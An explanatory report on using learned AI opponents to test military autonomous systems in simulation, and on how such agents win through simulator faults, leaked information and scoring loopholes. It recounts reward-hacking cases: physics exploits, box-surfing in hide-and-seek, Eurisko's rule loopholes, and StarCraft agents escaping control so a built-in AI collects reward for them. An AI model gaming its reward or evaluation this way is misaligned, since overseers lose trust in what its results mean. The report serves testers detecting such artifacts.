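# Simulator exploitation by learned opponents and the validity of simulated adversaries in military testing

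## Learned opponents, simulators and what a win can mean

Armed forces test new weapons and vehicles against an opponent. On a range, people play the opponent; in a computer simulation, software does. Testers call that software the red agent, and they call the autonomous system being tested the system under test, or blue. Traditionally the red agent follows a script. In some newer projects it learns by playing the same simulated engagement thousands of times and keeping the behaviour that wins. A learned opponent can expose a weakness that no designer thought of. It can also win for reasons that would never arise in a real fight, because the simulation contains an error, gives the agent information that no real enemy could collect, or lets it steer more precisely than any crew could. A test report that counts all these wins alike will mislead whoever has to decide whether the system is ready.

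### Why testers train the opponent

Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, write that developers usually build a simulated enemy by interviewing experts, modeling what the experts know, and programming the model as rules. The process is slow and loses knowledge at each step, and the resulting opponents are so predictable that instructors in pilot training have to steer many of them by hand. Predictability is a bigger problem in testing, because a system tuned against a script can score well by fitting that script. Running the test a thousand times with random weather doesn't solve this, because the enemy's attack stays the same.

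Scripts also carry the assumptions of their writers, who mostly work for the blue side. This is a central complaint of *Are You REDy?*, a 2026 article in The Defence Horizon Journal about the German project GhostPlay. The article argues that random variation does not fix this, because chance alone does not produce an enemy that finds a flaw and then exploits it systematically.

A learned agent searches for such flaws. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that all the defending agents in a cyber defence simulator scored significantly lower against an attacker that had learned by trial and error. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) argues that an intruder can exploit the policy that sets patrol robots' routes if the intruder can predict it.

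GhostPlay applies the idea to air defence. The Bundeswehr's technology research centre launched the project in 2021. By 2023 its developers were offering it to procurement officials as a way to find shortcomings in unmanned systems and counter-drone guns at the design stage, according to Defense News' *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch* (2023). In GhostPlay's WILD HORNETS study, red swarms of loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and then dive on it) attacked a short-range air defence modelled on the German Gepard anti-aircraft gun. Against an automated Gepard, a swarm that flew low and slow succeeded in 4 missions out of 10, and in 8 out of 10 once its members had learned to coordinate. These results come from a simulator that used only open-source data, and the centre that sponsored GhostPlay also funded the article reporting them. In April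 2026 21strategies, a company in the GhostPlay consortium, presented a way to add self-learning red forces to simulators that armed forces already use, in ITEC's *From scripted to adaptive* (2026).

*Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) uses learning agents to test plans rather than machines. The agents carry out a battalion's plan of attack as skilfully as the plan allows, and analysts then look at where the plan fails.

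A learned opponent can still be a weak one. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) cites several studies in which learned agents did well in small combat simulations and poorly in larger ones. When the red side loses, the reason may be a sound defence or an undertrained attacker.

### How a red agent learns

The usual method is reinforcement learning, training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Chance, Pender and colleagues describe it in enough detail to follow each step in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. In a project of the British defence laboratory Dstl, they trained a red force of aircraft, armour and a frigate to stop blue tanks from capturing two bridges.

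At each step, the simulator gives every red unit an observation, which is a list of numbers about the other units: distance, relative position on three axes, identity, side, type, damage and remaining ammunition. An enemy appears in the list only if it has come within range of the red unit's own sensors or the red unit has heard of it over communications. A commander knows how much ammunition friendly units have left, but radar does not measure how many missiles an enemy still carries. If the simulator fills in that number for enemy units, it creates an information leak, meaning that the red agent knows something in simulation that a real adversary would not.

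The agent's policy, a rule usually implemented as a neural network, then turns the observation into a probability for each permitted action, and the software selects one at random using those probabilities. Here a unit could move one two-kilometre cell north, south, east or west, or use its weapon or countermeasure. The simulator then advances ten seconds and calculates the results.

The third step is the reward. A red unit earned a point for destroying a blue unit, every surviving red unit earned another once no blue armour remained, and a small ongoing penalty discouraged waiting. Chance and colleagues deliberately rewarded outcomes rather than methods, so that the agent might find new methods.

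Last, after a batch of play, the training software updates the policy. It compares how each action turned out with how the agent's own estimate had predicted it would turn out, then makes the better-than-expected actions more probable and the others less so. The algorithm in this case, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far one batch can shift the probabilities, since a single lucky streak could otherwise wreck a policy that works. Then the loop starts again. Over many rounds it pushes the policy π towards the largest possible value of

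E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum of the rewards R for taking action a in state s at each time t, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression has no term for realism. Whatever raises the sum inside the simulator, the update reinforces.

After 17,587 simulated campaigns, the red force won 91% of its evaluation runs, compared with 27% for a plan that a human user had written. Replays showed aircraft waiting at the edge of the air defences' range until they could all strike together, and fighters guarding the ground station that relayed satellite observations. An officer would probably recognise both tactics. But the platforms, weapons and sensors were generic by design, so the 91% does not measure how any real force would perform. Chance and colleagues also caution that a real red commander might not accept the risks the agent took.

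In self-play, an agent trains against a copy or an earlier version of itself, so its opposition gets harder as it improves. Four of the 24 groups of studies that Gorton and colleagues surveyed use self-play. When the two sides have different equipment, such as a drone swarm and an air-defence gun, two policies can take turns training. GhostPlay trains red until it succeeds, then trains blue to counter it, and repeats the cycle, aiming for policies that no opponent can exploit. Training only red, against a frozen copy of the system under test, finds that system's particular weaknesses, while self-play produces a more general opponent that may never probe them. Neither method removes faults in the simulator, because both sides train inside it.

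A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could play red by reading a written account of the situation and answering with written orders. It may need no training in the simulator, so it has fewer chances to stumble on a physics error over millions of trials. However, it can give orders that the simulator cannot execute, and its picture of the enemy comes from text. Möbius and colleagues ran into the first problem when they gave an earlier learned agent a language-based set of commands. They abandoned that approach because there were so many possible commands and they were so often invalid. The second problem is relevant to the plans of Eliahu Niewood, the US Air Force department's director of studies and analysis. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood plans to use the same AI tools for red as for blue and sees a possible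 use for "personas" of commanders, but also warned that adversaries may think differently. A persona described by blue analysts can carry the same bias as a script they write.

Some adaptive opponents do not fit these types. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a US Marine Corps competition, scheduled for December 2026 to April 2027, whose AI adversary uses game-theoretic planning to revise its course of action during play. The competition tests people rather than an autonomous system.

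### Where a simulator can be wrong

A combat simulator combines separate models, and an error in any of them can decide an engagement. The motion model determines how platforms move and what stops them. Some of the studies in Gorton and colleagues' survey confine aircraft to two dimensions, which rules out every tactic that depends on climbing or diving. The sensor model determines what each unit detects. In the simpler of the two simulators that Chance and colleagues used, a sensor first gives a unit's position, then at closer range its type, then its side and condition. Real sensors also report false contacts, and a model that omits them makes whichever side relies on the sensor look more capable than it is.

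Weapon models mostly use probabilities. Command: Modern Operations, the more detailed simulator in the same study, resolves engagements by chance, with odds that depend on unit type, sensors, weapons and the operators' experience. If the odds are wrong for one unusual angle of approach, a learned agent will tend to learn to approach from that angle. Communications models determine which messages arrive, how late they are, and how jamming affects them.

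On top of the physics, a simulator has rules and scoring that determine when a run ends, who has won and what earns reward. In a second scenario, the defence of a stretch of coast, Chance and colleagues gave red half a point just for moving a unit, which helps training but corresponds to nothing in war. Möbius and colleagues' reward function grew past 200 lines of code and became hard to understand or predict.

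The software interface converts the simulator's state into observations for the agent and the agent's choices into orders. It also has access to ground truth, the simulator's exact record of where everything is and what it is doing, so a single coding error can pass some of that record to red. If the interface accepts new orders for every unit at every tick, red can command its forces faster than any staff could.

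A simulator artifact is a feature of the simulation with no counterpart in the real engagement, such as a physics error or a scoring rule. A more detailed simulation does not necessarily have fewer artifacts. GhostPlay models terrain and buildings down to ten centimetres, but that is little evidence that its radar model is right. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* argues more optimistically that robots are easier to simulate than people and so leave a smaller gap between simulation and reality. That seems fair for the robot's own software, which can often run unchanged in the simulator, but the argument does not extend to the weather, the sensors or the human attackers.

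### Verification, validation and accreditation

Official test manuals divide the checking of a simulator into three tasks. Verification checks whether the software matches its design, for example whether a simulated radar has the 20-kilometre range that the design specifies. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for a stated use. A correctly programmed range of 20 kilometres is still wrong if the real radar reaches only 12 in rain. Accreditation is the official decision, based on evidence from verification and validation, that the model is acceptable for that use.

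A simulator is validated only for a stated use. One that trains pilots well has been shown to work in the situations that pilots and scripted enemies get into. A learned agent goes wherever the reward is, and may spend most of its time in conditions that nobody has compared with reality, so the earlier validation does not cover them. The threat representation, which is the model of the adversary's equipment, sensors, weapons and behaviour, also needs validating. When that behaviour is learned, there is no longer a document describing it that an intelligence analyst can read and approve.

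### What a red win can mean

The following example and its numbers are invented. A navy is testing an uncrewed patrol boat that defends a harbour. The patrol boat has a radar and a camera that sweeps from side to side, and its software chooses which contacts to chase. The red agent controls two small fast boats and wins if either reaches the fuel pier. After training, red wins 60 runs out of 100.

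In 15 of those wins, one red boat shows itself to the north, the drone boat chases it too far, and the other red boat slips in from the south. The weakness is real, and the strategy that exploits it is available, meaning that a real adversary could carry it out with its own sensors, equipment, people and knowledge. It needs only two boats and watches to coordinate them. A given commander might not risk the decoy's crew, but Chance and colleagues argue that blue should prepare for high-risk strategies anyway.

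In another 20 runs, a red boat dashes forward only while the camera points away. The drone boat will have the same blind interval at sea. But the agent times its dashes by the camera's exact bearing, which the interface copied from ground truth and which no crew could read from a kilometre away at night. The navy should therefore not count these runs as evidence of what today's enemy can do. It should still hear about the weakness, because a less regular sweep might fix it easily and a later adversary might have better optics.

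A further 20 wins are artifacts of the simulator. A floating boom five metres thick closes part of the harbour mouth, and the simulator checks for collisions once a second. A boat at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres between checks, so it can be in front of the boom at one check and behind it at the next. The agent has learned to aim for the boom at full speed. This is a fault for the simulator's programmers to fix, not the drone boat's designers.

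That leaves five undetermined cases, in which a red boat follows closely behind the evening ferry and the drone boat's radar loses it in the wake. Real radars do lose small targets in disturbed water, but the simulated result depends on a wake model that nobody has checked against recordings. Until someone does, neither "weakness" nor "artifact" is justified. In a similar case from GhostPlay, drones learned to call in heavier missiles against a mast-mounted radar that they could not destroy themselves. *Are You REDy?* acknowledges that it is too early to tell whether this would succeed in combat.

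The 60% figure mixes all of these. Counting only the decoy wins lowers it to 15%, or to 20% if the ferry trick proves genuine and its wins are added. These lower figures don't measure the real danger either, because training rewarded the route through the boom and the agent practised the decoy less than it might have. If the boom were repaired and the agent retrained, the decoy alone could win 50 runs.

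A simulator can also make the opposite error and leave out something real attackers would use, in which case the learned opponent has no win to examine. Suppose the likely attackers own fishing boats and would come in at dawn among the local fleet. If the simulator contains a ferry but no fishing boats, training cannot produce that attack, and the drone boat's score will be too high. Such omissions are easy to make. Half of the air-combat studies in Gorton and colleagues' survey gave the agent weapons, but only a few let it choose when to use its radar or countermeasures. An agent that cannot control its radar cannot discover the advantage of turning it off.

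People can also remove a tactic on purpose. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US exercise, the red commander Paul Van Riper won major victories in the opening hours with unconventional tactics. *Are You REDy?* recounts that the organisers restarted the exercise and put strict constraints on red so that blue would succeed.

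## How agents win through faults in the simulator

In the invented harbour example, the red boats could learn to jump the boom without being told that the simulator checked for collisions only once a second. They tried many approaches during training, a few happened to pass the boom, and the updates made those approaches more frequent. Any method that tries many strategies and keeps the highest-scoring ones can exploit faults this way, with or without a neural network. Most of the well-documented cases come from games and robotics, and some are decades old.

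### Why optimisation finds faults

The score that a simulator gives a strategy has two parts:

simulated win rate = true win rate + simulator error.

Training selects strategies by their simulated score, which is the sum of a strategy's real merit and the simulator's error. A strategy can score highest because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and the more strategies training compares, the larger the favourable errors it can select. The score also rises if the simulator leaks information to the agent or gives it control that no crew could match.

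To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose every red strategy would win 50% of real engagements. The simulator's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two thirds of the strategies score between 45% and 55%. The best of 1,000 strategies scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 16 points, so it appears to win about 66%. The best of a million scores on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean and appears to win about 74%, but both strategies would still win only 50% of real engagements.

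More runs won't reveal the simulator's error. Luck could also produce a score of 66%, since a strategy that wins half the time has a standard error of 5 points over 100 runs, and the best of 1,000 such scores would be about 66%. When the tester runs that winner again with fresh random numbers, its score falls back to about 50%. But a fault in the simulator helps a strategy every time, so a strategy that scored 66% because of a fault will score 66% over the next ten thousand runs as well, with a narrow margin of error that makes the score look reliable.

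Real strategies differ in quality, so selection favors both strategies that are better and strategies that the simulator overrates. If true win rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer among 1,000 strategies has an apparent win rate of about 73% and a true win rate of about 61%, so half of its apparent advantage is error. If the true differences are twice as large, only a fifth is error.

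The errors are not independent, because two attacks that differ by ten metres meet the same radar model and the same mistakes in it. A million variants therefore amount to far fewer than a million independent draws. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all strategies, the best of a million stands out by about 12 points instead of 24. The common part still shifts every strategy's score together, so comparing strategies with one another can't reveal it.

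Reinforcement learning also finds faults more easily when similar strategies share them, because it can move from a strategy that benefits a little to one that benefits more instead of sampling at random. The gains from real faults do not follow a bell curve either. Most routes through the harbour never touch the boom, and the few that do gain enormously. Suppose one strategy in 10,000 triggers a fault that guarantees victory. A random search of 1,000 strategies has about a 10% chance of including one, while a search of a million will include about a hundred. A simulator with a fault like this can appear sound through years of ordinary use and then fail completely when an agent trains in it.

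Military research already runs this many trials. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the US Army Research Laboratory trained an "artificial commander" for a brigade-scale attack. One training run simulated 212,000 battles in 44 hours in OpSim, a military planning simulator. These battles reached far more of the simulator's possible states than any staff exercise could, though they did not amount to 212,000 independent strategies, for the reasons just given.

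### Errors in physics and arithmetic

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These programs copy a design with random changes, score each copy, and repeat the process with the high scorers. Lehman and colleagues conclude that this process amplifies small flaws in simulated physics.

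In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with joints controlled by small neural networks. His simulator used Euler's method, which calculates where everything will be after a short step by treating the current speeds and forces as constant during that step. This works for ordinary motion, but in very fast motion the forces change a lot within a step and the errors accumulate. Some creatures meant to swim evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Jumping creatures exploited a different bug: when two corners of a body touched in a particular way, the collision code threw the creature into the air. After Sims fixed both faults, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

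In a later project on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures shrank to a few cells, and the steps became long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground without being detected. The simulator then corrected the impossible position with an upward push, and repeated pushes let the creatures vibrate across the floor. The creature's design controlled how accurately the software simulated it. A combat simulator that models small or distant units more coarsely, which is a sensible way to save time, could have a fault that a red agent could exploit in the same way.

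Lehman and colleagues also include a non-combat case involving military equipment. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The software commanded forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the landing was scored as putting no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt suspected the simulator because success had come too easily. A red agent's learning curve can reveal the same suspiciously fast success.

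The agents in these examples had no opponent. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two opposing teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored otherwise. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers thought this would be the last new strategy to emerge.

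By 380 million games the seekers had learned to "surf". A seeker used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, took hold of the box, and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the movement command applied a force to the agent whether or not it was standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could hold the box and push both of them along. Nobody had noticed this fault through hundreds of millions of games, because the seekers had easier ways to win until the hiders locked the ramps away.

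The hiders then learned to lock every box before building anything, though teams of one or two often ran out of time. Similarly, if a military developer trains blue against red, blue could learn to guard against an attack that exists only in the simulator and have less time or ammunition left for real ones. Blue's score may recover, which would make this change look like progress.

### Rules and scoring

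Agents can exploit the scoring rules even when the simulated physics is correct. Sims wanted creatures that walked, so he scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well because they moved quickly as they fell over. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

According to Goecks and colleagues, Walsh and colleagues compared ten games with ten real command tasks. They found that the games differed greatly from the tasks, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

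One of the oldest examples comes from Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its fleet tournaments, players spent a trillion imaginary credits on warships, following more than a hundred pages of design rules, and then fought each other's fleets. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had never played the game. He gave the rules to his program Eurisko, which altered fleet designs, tested them against each other in simulation, and derived new design principles from the differences between winners and losers. Eurisko ran some 10,000 simulated battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

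The game's designers had run a mathematical model and concluded that about 20 giant ships made the best fleet. Most entrants at the 1981 tournament brought similar fleets. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the typical battle described in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), Eurisko lost 15 ships and the enemy 5 in the first exchange of fire. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Several opponents resigned early, and one never fired a shot.

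Some of this might work in other settings, since many cheap units do sometimes beat a few expensive ones. Other features worked only because of the rulebook. The rules for distributing damage let a laser absorb enemy hits, so most of Eurisko's ships carried a single laser that was useless as a weapon. The fleet also included one tiny, unarmed ship too agile for any normal enemy to hit. If Eurisko was losing, it could leave that ship alone at the front, withdraw the others for repairs, and restart the battle, with no limit on how often. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who checked the numbers and conceded without a fight. Lenat describes the program's innovations as "loopholes" in the rules.

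The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. In a companion paper, Lenat writes that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink, so that it would not lower the fleet's agility. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results after about every 12 hours of running time, threw out bad principles, and claimed 60% of the credit. Eurisko also did not use reinforcement learning. Traveller's rules don't represent any real battle, so a tactic in the game is a loophole only in the sense that the designers didn't intend it. A military simulator's rules do represent real combat, so a tester can check whether real damage works the way the simulator models it. A tactic's strangeness alone is little evidence of a fault in the simulator.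 In Go, where the simulated game and the real one are identical, trained attackers have beaten very strong programs with moves that look absurd.

An agent can also win by exploiting the connection between the learning software and the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II that researchers use to train teams of agents. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently, and the agents collected the reward. If a red agent did this in a military test, blue would be fighting a script while the report described a learned opponent. When Goecks and colleagues adapted StarCraft II for their brigade scenario, they altered the blue units so that none would attack or defend without an order,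 which incidentally prevents an agent commanding blue from winning this way.

An agent can also win by crashing its opponent's software. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas in which programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player made moves on extremely distant squares. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include those squares, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. If a red agent wins this way by crashing blue's own software, such as its tracking program, with an input that a real enemy could produce, it has found a serious weakness that the developers need to know about. If the crash happens in code that exists only in the simulator, the win is an artifact and reveals nothing about blue.

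### Opponents and chance events that repeat

A simulator generates chance events with a formula that starts from a number called the random seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of hits, misses and gusts of wind. If training always uses one seed and blue always responds in the same way, a missile that misses red at second 40 will miss again whenever red repeats its actions up to that moment. Red can then memorise those actions instead of learning to evade the missile, and fly straight at a launcher that would shoot it down half the time in reality.

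Lehman and colleagues describe a close parallel, in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve networks that could learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. They solved the problem by shuffling the order.

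Military testers need to use randomisation with some care, because real systems can be predictable too. If blue's actual software always chases the nearest contact, a red agent that exploits the habit has found a real weakness, and randomising blue's choice of target would hide it. Testers should keep the habits of the system under test and remove repetition only from the weather, the random draws and the scripted units around blue.

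Repeating the same tests can also make blue look better than it is. In another experiment from the collection, Charles Ofria tested mutated digital organisms in a separate environment and eliminated any that copied themselves faster than their parents. Because the test always used the same inputs, organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs and copied quickly everywhere else. When Ofria randomised the inputs, some organisms performed the speed-giving tasks only about half the time, so many passed by chance. A blue system that its developers have tuned on a fixed set of scenarios may pass that set for a similar reason, without anybody intending it.

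Too little variety in training also weakens the opponent. Baker and colleagues found that hide-and-seek teams trained in less randomised arenas went through fewer stages of strategy and sometimes settled on cruder ones, such as running away behind a box.

Some published results are hard to interpret because the agent practiced against a single scripted opponent. In the StarCraft II version of their scenario, Goecks and colleagues trained a blue commander on 8,000 battles against a built-in bot that followed handwritten rules. The commander then scored slightly higher than a human player who had fought the bot only ten times. Part of the difference may reflect the commander's greater familiarity with that bot's behavior, and ten battles are too few to establish a small advantage.

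### Costs that the simulation leaves out

Eurisko could lose half its fleet in one battle without weakening itself for the next, because the tournament restored every winner's ships between rounds. An admiral who won the same way would have to fight the next battle with 46 ships, most likely damaged. The rules described each battle in great detail but ignored how its losses would affect the rest of the war. Simulated engagements usually end when one side has won or time runs out, so training on them doesn't reward a red agent for saving resources for later.

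Goecks and colleagues raise the concern that learned commanders in general will sacrifice units if that brings a higher total reward by the end of the scenario, where a human commander might refuse. They tried penalising losses, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. In OpSim, for example, the commander lost 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed and gained 1 for each enemy unit destroyed, so an even exchange left its score unchanged. It also lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between a unit and its goal. Keeping a unit 10 kilometres away for ten steps therefore lost as many points as having it destroyed, so the commander could score higher by losing a unit to save time. In the StarCraft II version, the commander gained 10 points for crossing a dry riverbed and lost 10 for losing a unit.

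Neither reward included fuel or ammunition, although OpSim tracks both, uses them to rank plans for human planners, and included them in the learning agent's observations. The agent could therefore observe its fuel level but had no incentive to act on it until the fuel ran out. The trained OpSim commander still did not waste its force. Compared with a commander built on doctrinal rules, it cut average blue losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised red losses from 5.4 to 8.4 by fighting with its most lethal companies and keeping the vulnerable ones out of contact. A poorly weighted reward permits an agent to sacrifice its units, but this result shows that the agent does not always do so.

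Fuel can determine whether a tactic is possible. In Chance and colleagues' project, the red aircraft waited at the edge of the air defences' range. How long real aircraft could do this depends on how much fuel they burn while waiting. A simulator without fuel consumption would remove that limit and make the tactic look better than it is.

### What a current air-combat simulator omits

Every simulator leaves things out, and some developers state the omissions clearly. One example is BVR Sim, an open-source environment for training fighter aircraft in "beyond visual range" combat, in which pilots fire missiles at targets they can't see. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, present it as a research tool and not as an operational combat model. Its flight model is detailed. It covers several real fighter types and, in the software's faster version, calculates their motion in steps of at most a fiftieth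 of a second. But Sun and Tan list simplified radar and missile parameters among the limitations, along with incomplete modelling of electronic warfare, communications, terrain masking (hills that block a radar's view), weather and detailed countermeasures.

By default, the agent chooses only heading, altitude, speed and whether to fire. The simulator picks the target and the weapon, so a red agent trained this way can't learn how to divide targets among its aircraft. Its training opponents are mostly scripts, such as "aggressive" and "standoff", although the software also allows self-play.

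These gaps could lead red to learn tactics that would fail under jamming or in bad weather, and could also keep it from discovering an approach behind a ridge. Sun and Tan report no case of an agent exploiting these gaps, but this is weak evidence of safety because their multi-aircraft training used one run per algorithm and was meant only to check that the software worked with standard learning methods.

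Their other results do show how much one component can matter. They trained a policy only on the F-16, then tested it, without further training, in other aircraft against a scripted opponent. In the simulated F-22 it won 80% of 960 fights when the flight controller used settings made for the F-22, and none when the controller used the F-16's settings. In a separate test of one missile shot from about 16 nautical miles, changing the guidance method cut the time to impact from 36 seconds to 28. A target flying at 300 metres per second covers 2.4 kilometres in those eight seconds.

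Omitting false alarms can have an equally large effect, as a table in *The MAL Simulator* shows for cyber defence. With perfect alerts, a defender that followed simple rules scored about −6,100 on average. When the simulator gave false alerts and missed real ones at a rate of 1% per attack step, the same defender averaged about −61,700, while doing nothing scored about −81,000. A developer who tested the defender only with perfect alerts would have greatly overestimated its performance with imperfect ones.

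### The military record

Goecks and colleagues give the clearest published military example of a simulator exploit, though only in a single sentence. In early experiments, an agent used a deficiency in the simulator to drive armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. They don't say which of their two simulators was at fault or how much the agent gained. Their scenario centred on a dry riverbed with few crossing points, and the StarCraft II version awarded 10 points for getting across, so being able to cross impassable terrain would have been valuable there, although they don't make this connection. They add that such exploits often go unnoticed during training and are found only when someone studies the trained behaviour closely, which they think requires better visualisation tools. They also see a benefit in learning agents finding faults that the simulator's owners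 can then repair.

The other military examples are less direct evidence. Feldt's carrier brakes were an engineering problem with no enemy. The tactic GhostPlay's drones used against the mast-mounted radar may be sound, and their willingness to sacrifice units comes from the reward, so it would appear even in a simulator with perfect physics. Sims's creatures, the hide-and-seek teams, Eurisko and the StarCraft agents show that trained or evolved players find many kinds of faults, but they found them in worlds that nobody had validated for military use.

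Exploits may be more common than they appear from the public record. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug, and leave it out of the published paper, so the stories spread by word of mouth. Military developers may also stay silent for reasons of secrecy. The civilian record has the opposite bias, because Lehman and colleagues asked other researchers for anecdotes, received 90, and printed the best. Neither record shows how often a learned opponent wins through a fault, so a tester has no published rate to apply and has to examine the opponent's wins directly.

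## Establishing what the real adversary has and does

A tester who calls a winning tactic unrealistic needs a written description of the real adversary to compare it with, covering what the adversary owns, what it can detect, how its crews communicate and how they have fought. The tester should settle this description before training starts. Once a red agent has won, blue's developers have a reason to call the win impossible and red's developers have a reason to defend it. If the description is already settled, neither group can easily change it to suit its side.

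### Who decides what the enemy looks like

In the United States, the governing rule is Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, which took effect in September 2024 and replaced a 2009 version. It makes the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) the final validation authority for models of non-US forces and their capabilities. Each armed service has the same authority over models of its own forces. If a US Navy team simulates its own patrol boat against a foreign missile boat, the Navy therefore has final authority to validate the patrol boat model, and the DIA has final authority to validate the missile boat model.

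Several other offices do the work leading up to that decision. Under *Threat Representation*, guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, planners start by using intelligence assessments to identify which threats the system is likely to meet, in which regions and years, and which features of those threats matter most to the test. If the assessments lack detail, planners turn to engineering studies of particular weapons and to assessments of how a given country would operate its forces. The armed service then compares the real threat with its stand-in. DOT&E monitors the comparison and approves the stand-in through the test plan, which must also list any serious shortfall as a test limitation.

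DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, which predates the 2024 instruction, describes two more approvals. DOT&E approves the validation report through a joint office with the DIA, and the agency running the test then accredits the model for that test.

The joint office is the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity, or TETRA. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity*, a report on fiscal year 2025, TETRA supported 14 validation efforts that year, including work for the F-35 and B-21 aircraft. It keeps a database of more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment, and it helps obtain real foreign weapons for testers to measure. It also worked with a Pentagon countermeasures centre on upcoming tests of an autonomous Army transport vehicle. The centre found a way to imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade the vehicle's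 lidar, the laser sensor it uses to measure distances. A threat list copied from an older, crewed truck could easily have left out this attack, because a human driver doesn't rely on lidar.

The Pentagon reorganised DOT&E in May 2025. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) describes the aims as more agility, less bureaucratic friction and a focus on the office's core legal duties. DOT&E still issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) the following March, and TETRA's report for the year still cites Instruction 5000.61 as the rule it works under. But the fiscal year ended about four months after the reorganisation, so these reports are weak evidence of how much validation the smaller questions will get in future.

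The arrangement suits equipment better than learned behaviour. Validation needs what the Department of Defense calls a referent, a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. Flight data could serve as the referent for a missile, but there is none for a tactic that nobody has ever used. TETRA does assess adversary tactics as well as hardware, and for tests of space systems DOT&E wants the threats to follow a representative enemy plan, preferably under a designated opposing commander. But the DIA could validate a red agent's boats, radars and radios before training and still know nothing about the policy that training will produce. A practical way around this is to validate the components first and then check whether each winning strategy stays within what was validated.

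### Whether a real adversary could do it

The tester can check whether a strategy is available by asking five questions, and a strategy that fails any of them is unavailable. The details below add to the invented harbour example, in which one red boat lures the drone patrol boat north while another slips in from the south.

The tester checks whether the adversary can sense what the tactic requires. For every fact that the red agent reacts to, the tester asks which enemy sensor would supply it, how precisely, from how far away and after what delay. In the decoy attack, the southern crew needs to know that the patrol boat has turned north. A lookout with binoculars can see this from two kilometres on a clear day but not in fog, so the attack is possible only in some weather.

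The crew must also decide and communicate in time. Suppose the southern boat has to start within 40 seconds of the turn. A lookout takes 15 seconds to be sure of the turn and 10 to report it, and a leader ashore takes 20 to give the order. The total is 45 seconds, so the attack fails. But if the crew has agreed beforehand to go as soon as they see the turn, they need only the first 15 seconds. The tester should time the best arrangement that the adversary could plausibly organise, even if its usual chain of command is slower.

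Whether the adversary can execute the tactic depends on how its equipment performs in service. DOT&E lists using specification values when performance data are available as a common mistake. A boat that reaches 20 metres per second on flat water might reach only 12 in choppy water, so a tactic that needs 15 would depend on the weather.

The tester next asks whether the adversary has enough boats, fuel and crews to carry out the attack, absorb the losses and still achieve the attack's purpose. An adversary with four fast boats can lose two in one raid, but it can't lose two every week.

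The hardest thing to judge is whether the adversary could discover the tactic. A red agent may have fought the exact software of the system under test a million times. Suppose that, through a programming error, the patrol boat ignores any contact moving at between 11.8 and 12.0 metres per second. The agent will probably find this gap, but a crew that doesn't know about it and picks a speed at random between 5 and 20 metres per second has a 0.2/15, or about 1.3%, chance of hitting it. Over ten raids at independently chosen speeds, the chance of hitting it at least once is about 13%.

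But an adversary that captures a patrol boat or steals the software doesn't have to guess, because it can run the same search that the tester ran. It is therefore useful to state what access the adversary would need, such as "a working copy of the software" or "a month of watching from the shore". The decoy attack needs very little access, since luring a guard away from a gate is an old trick.

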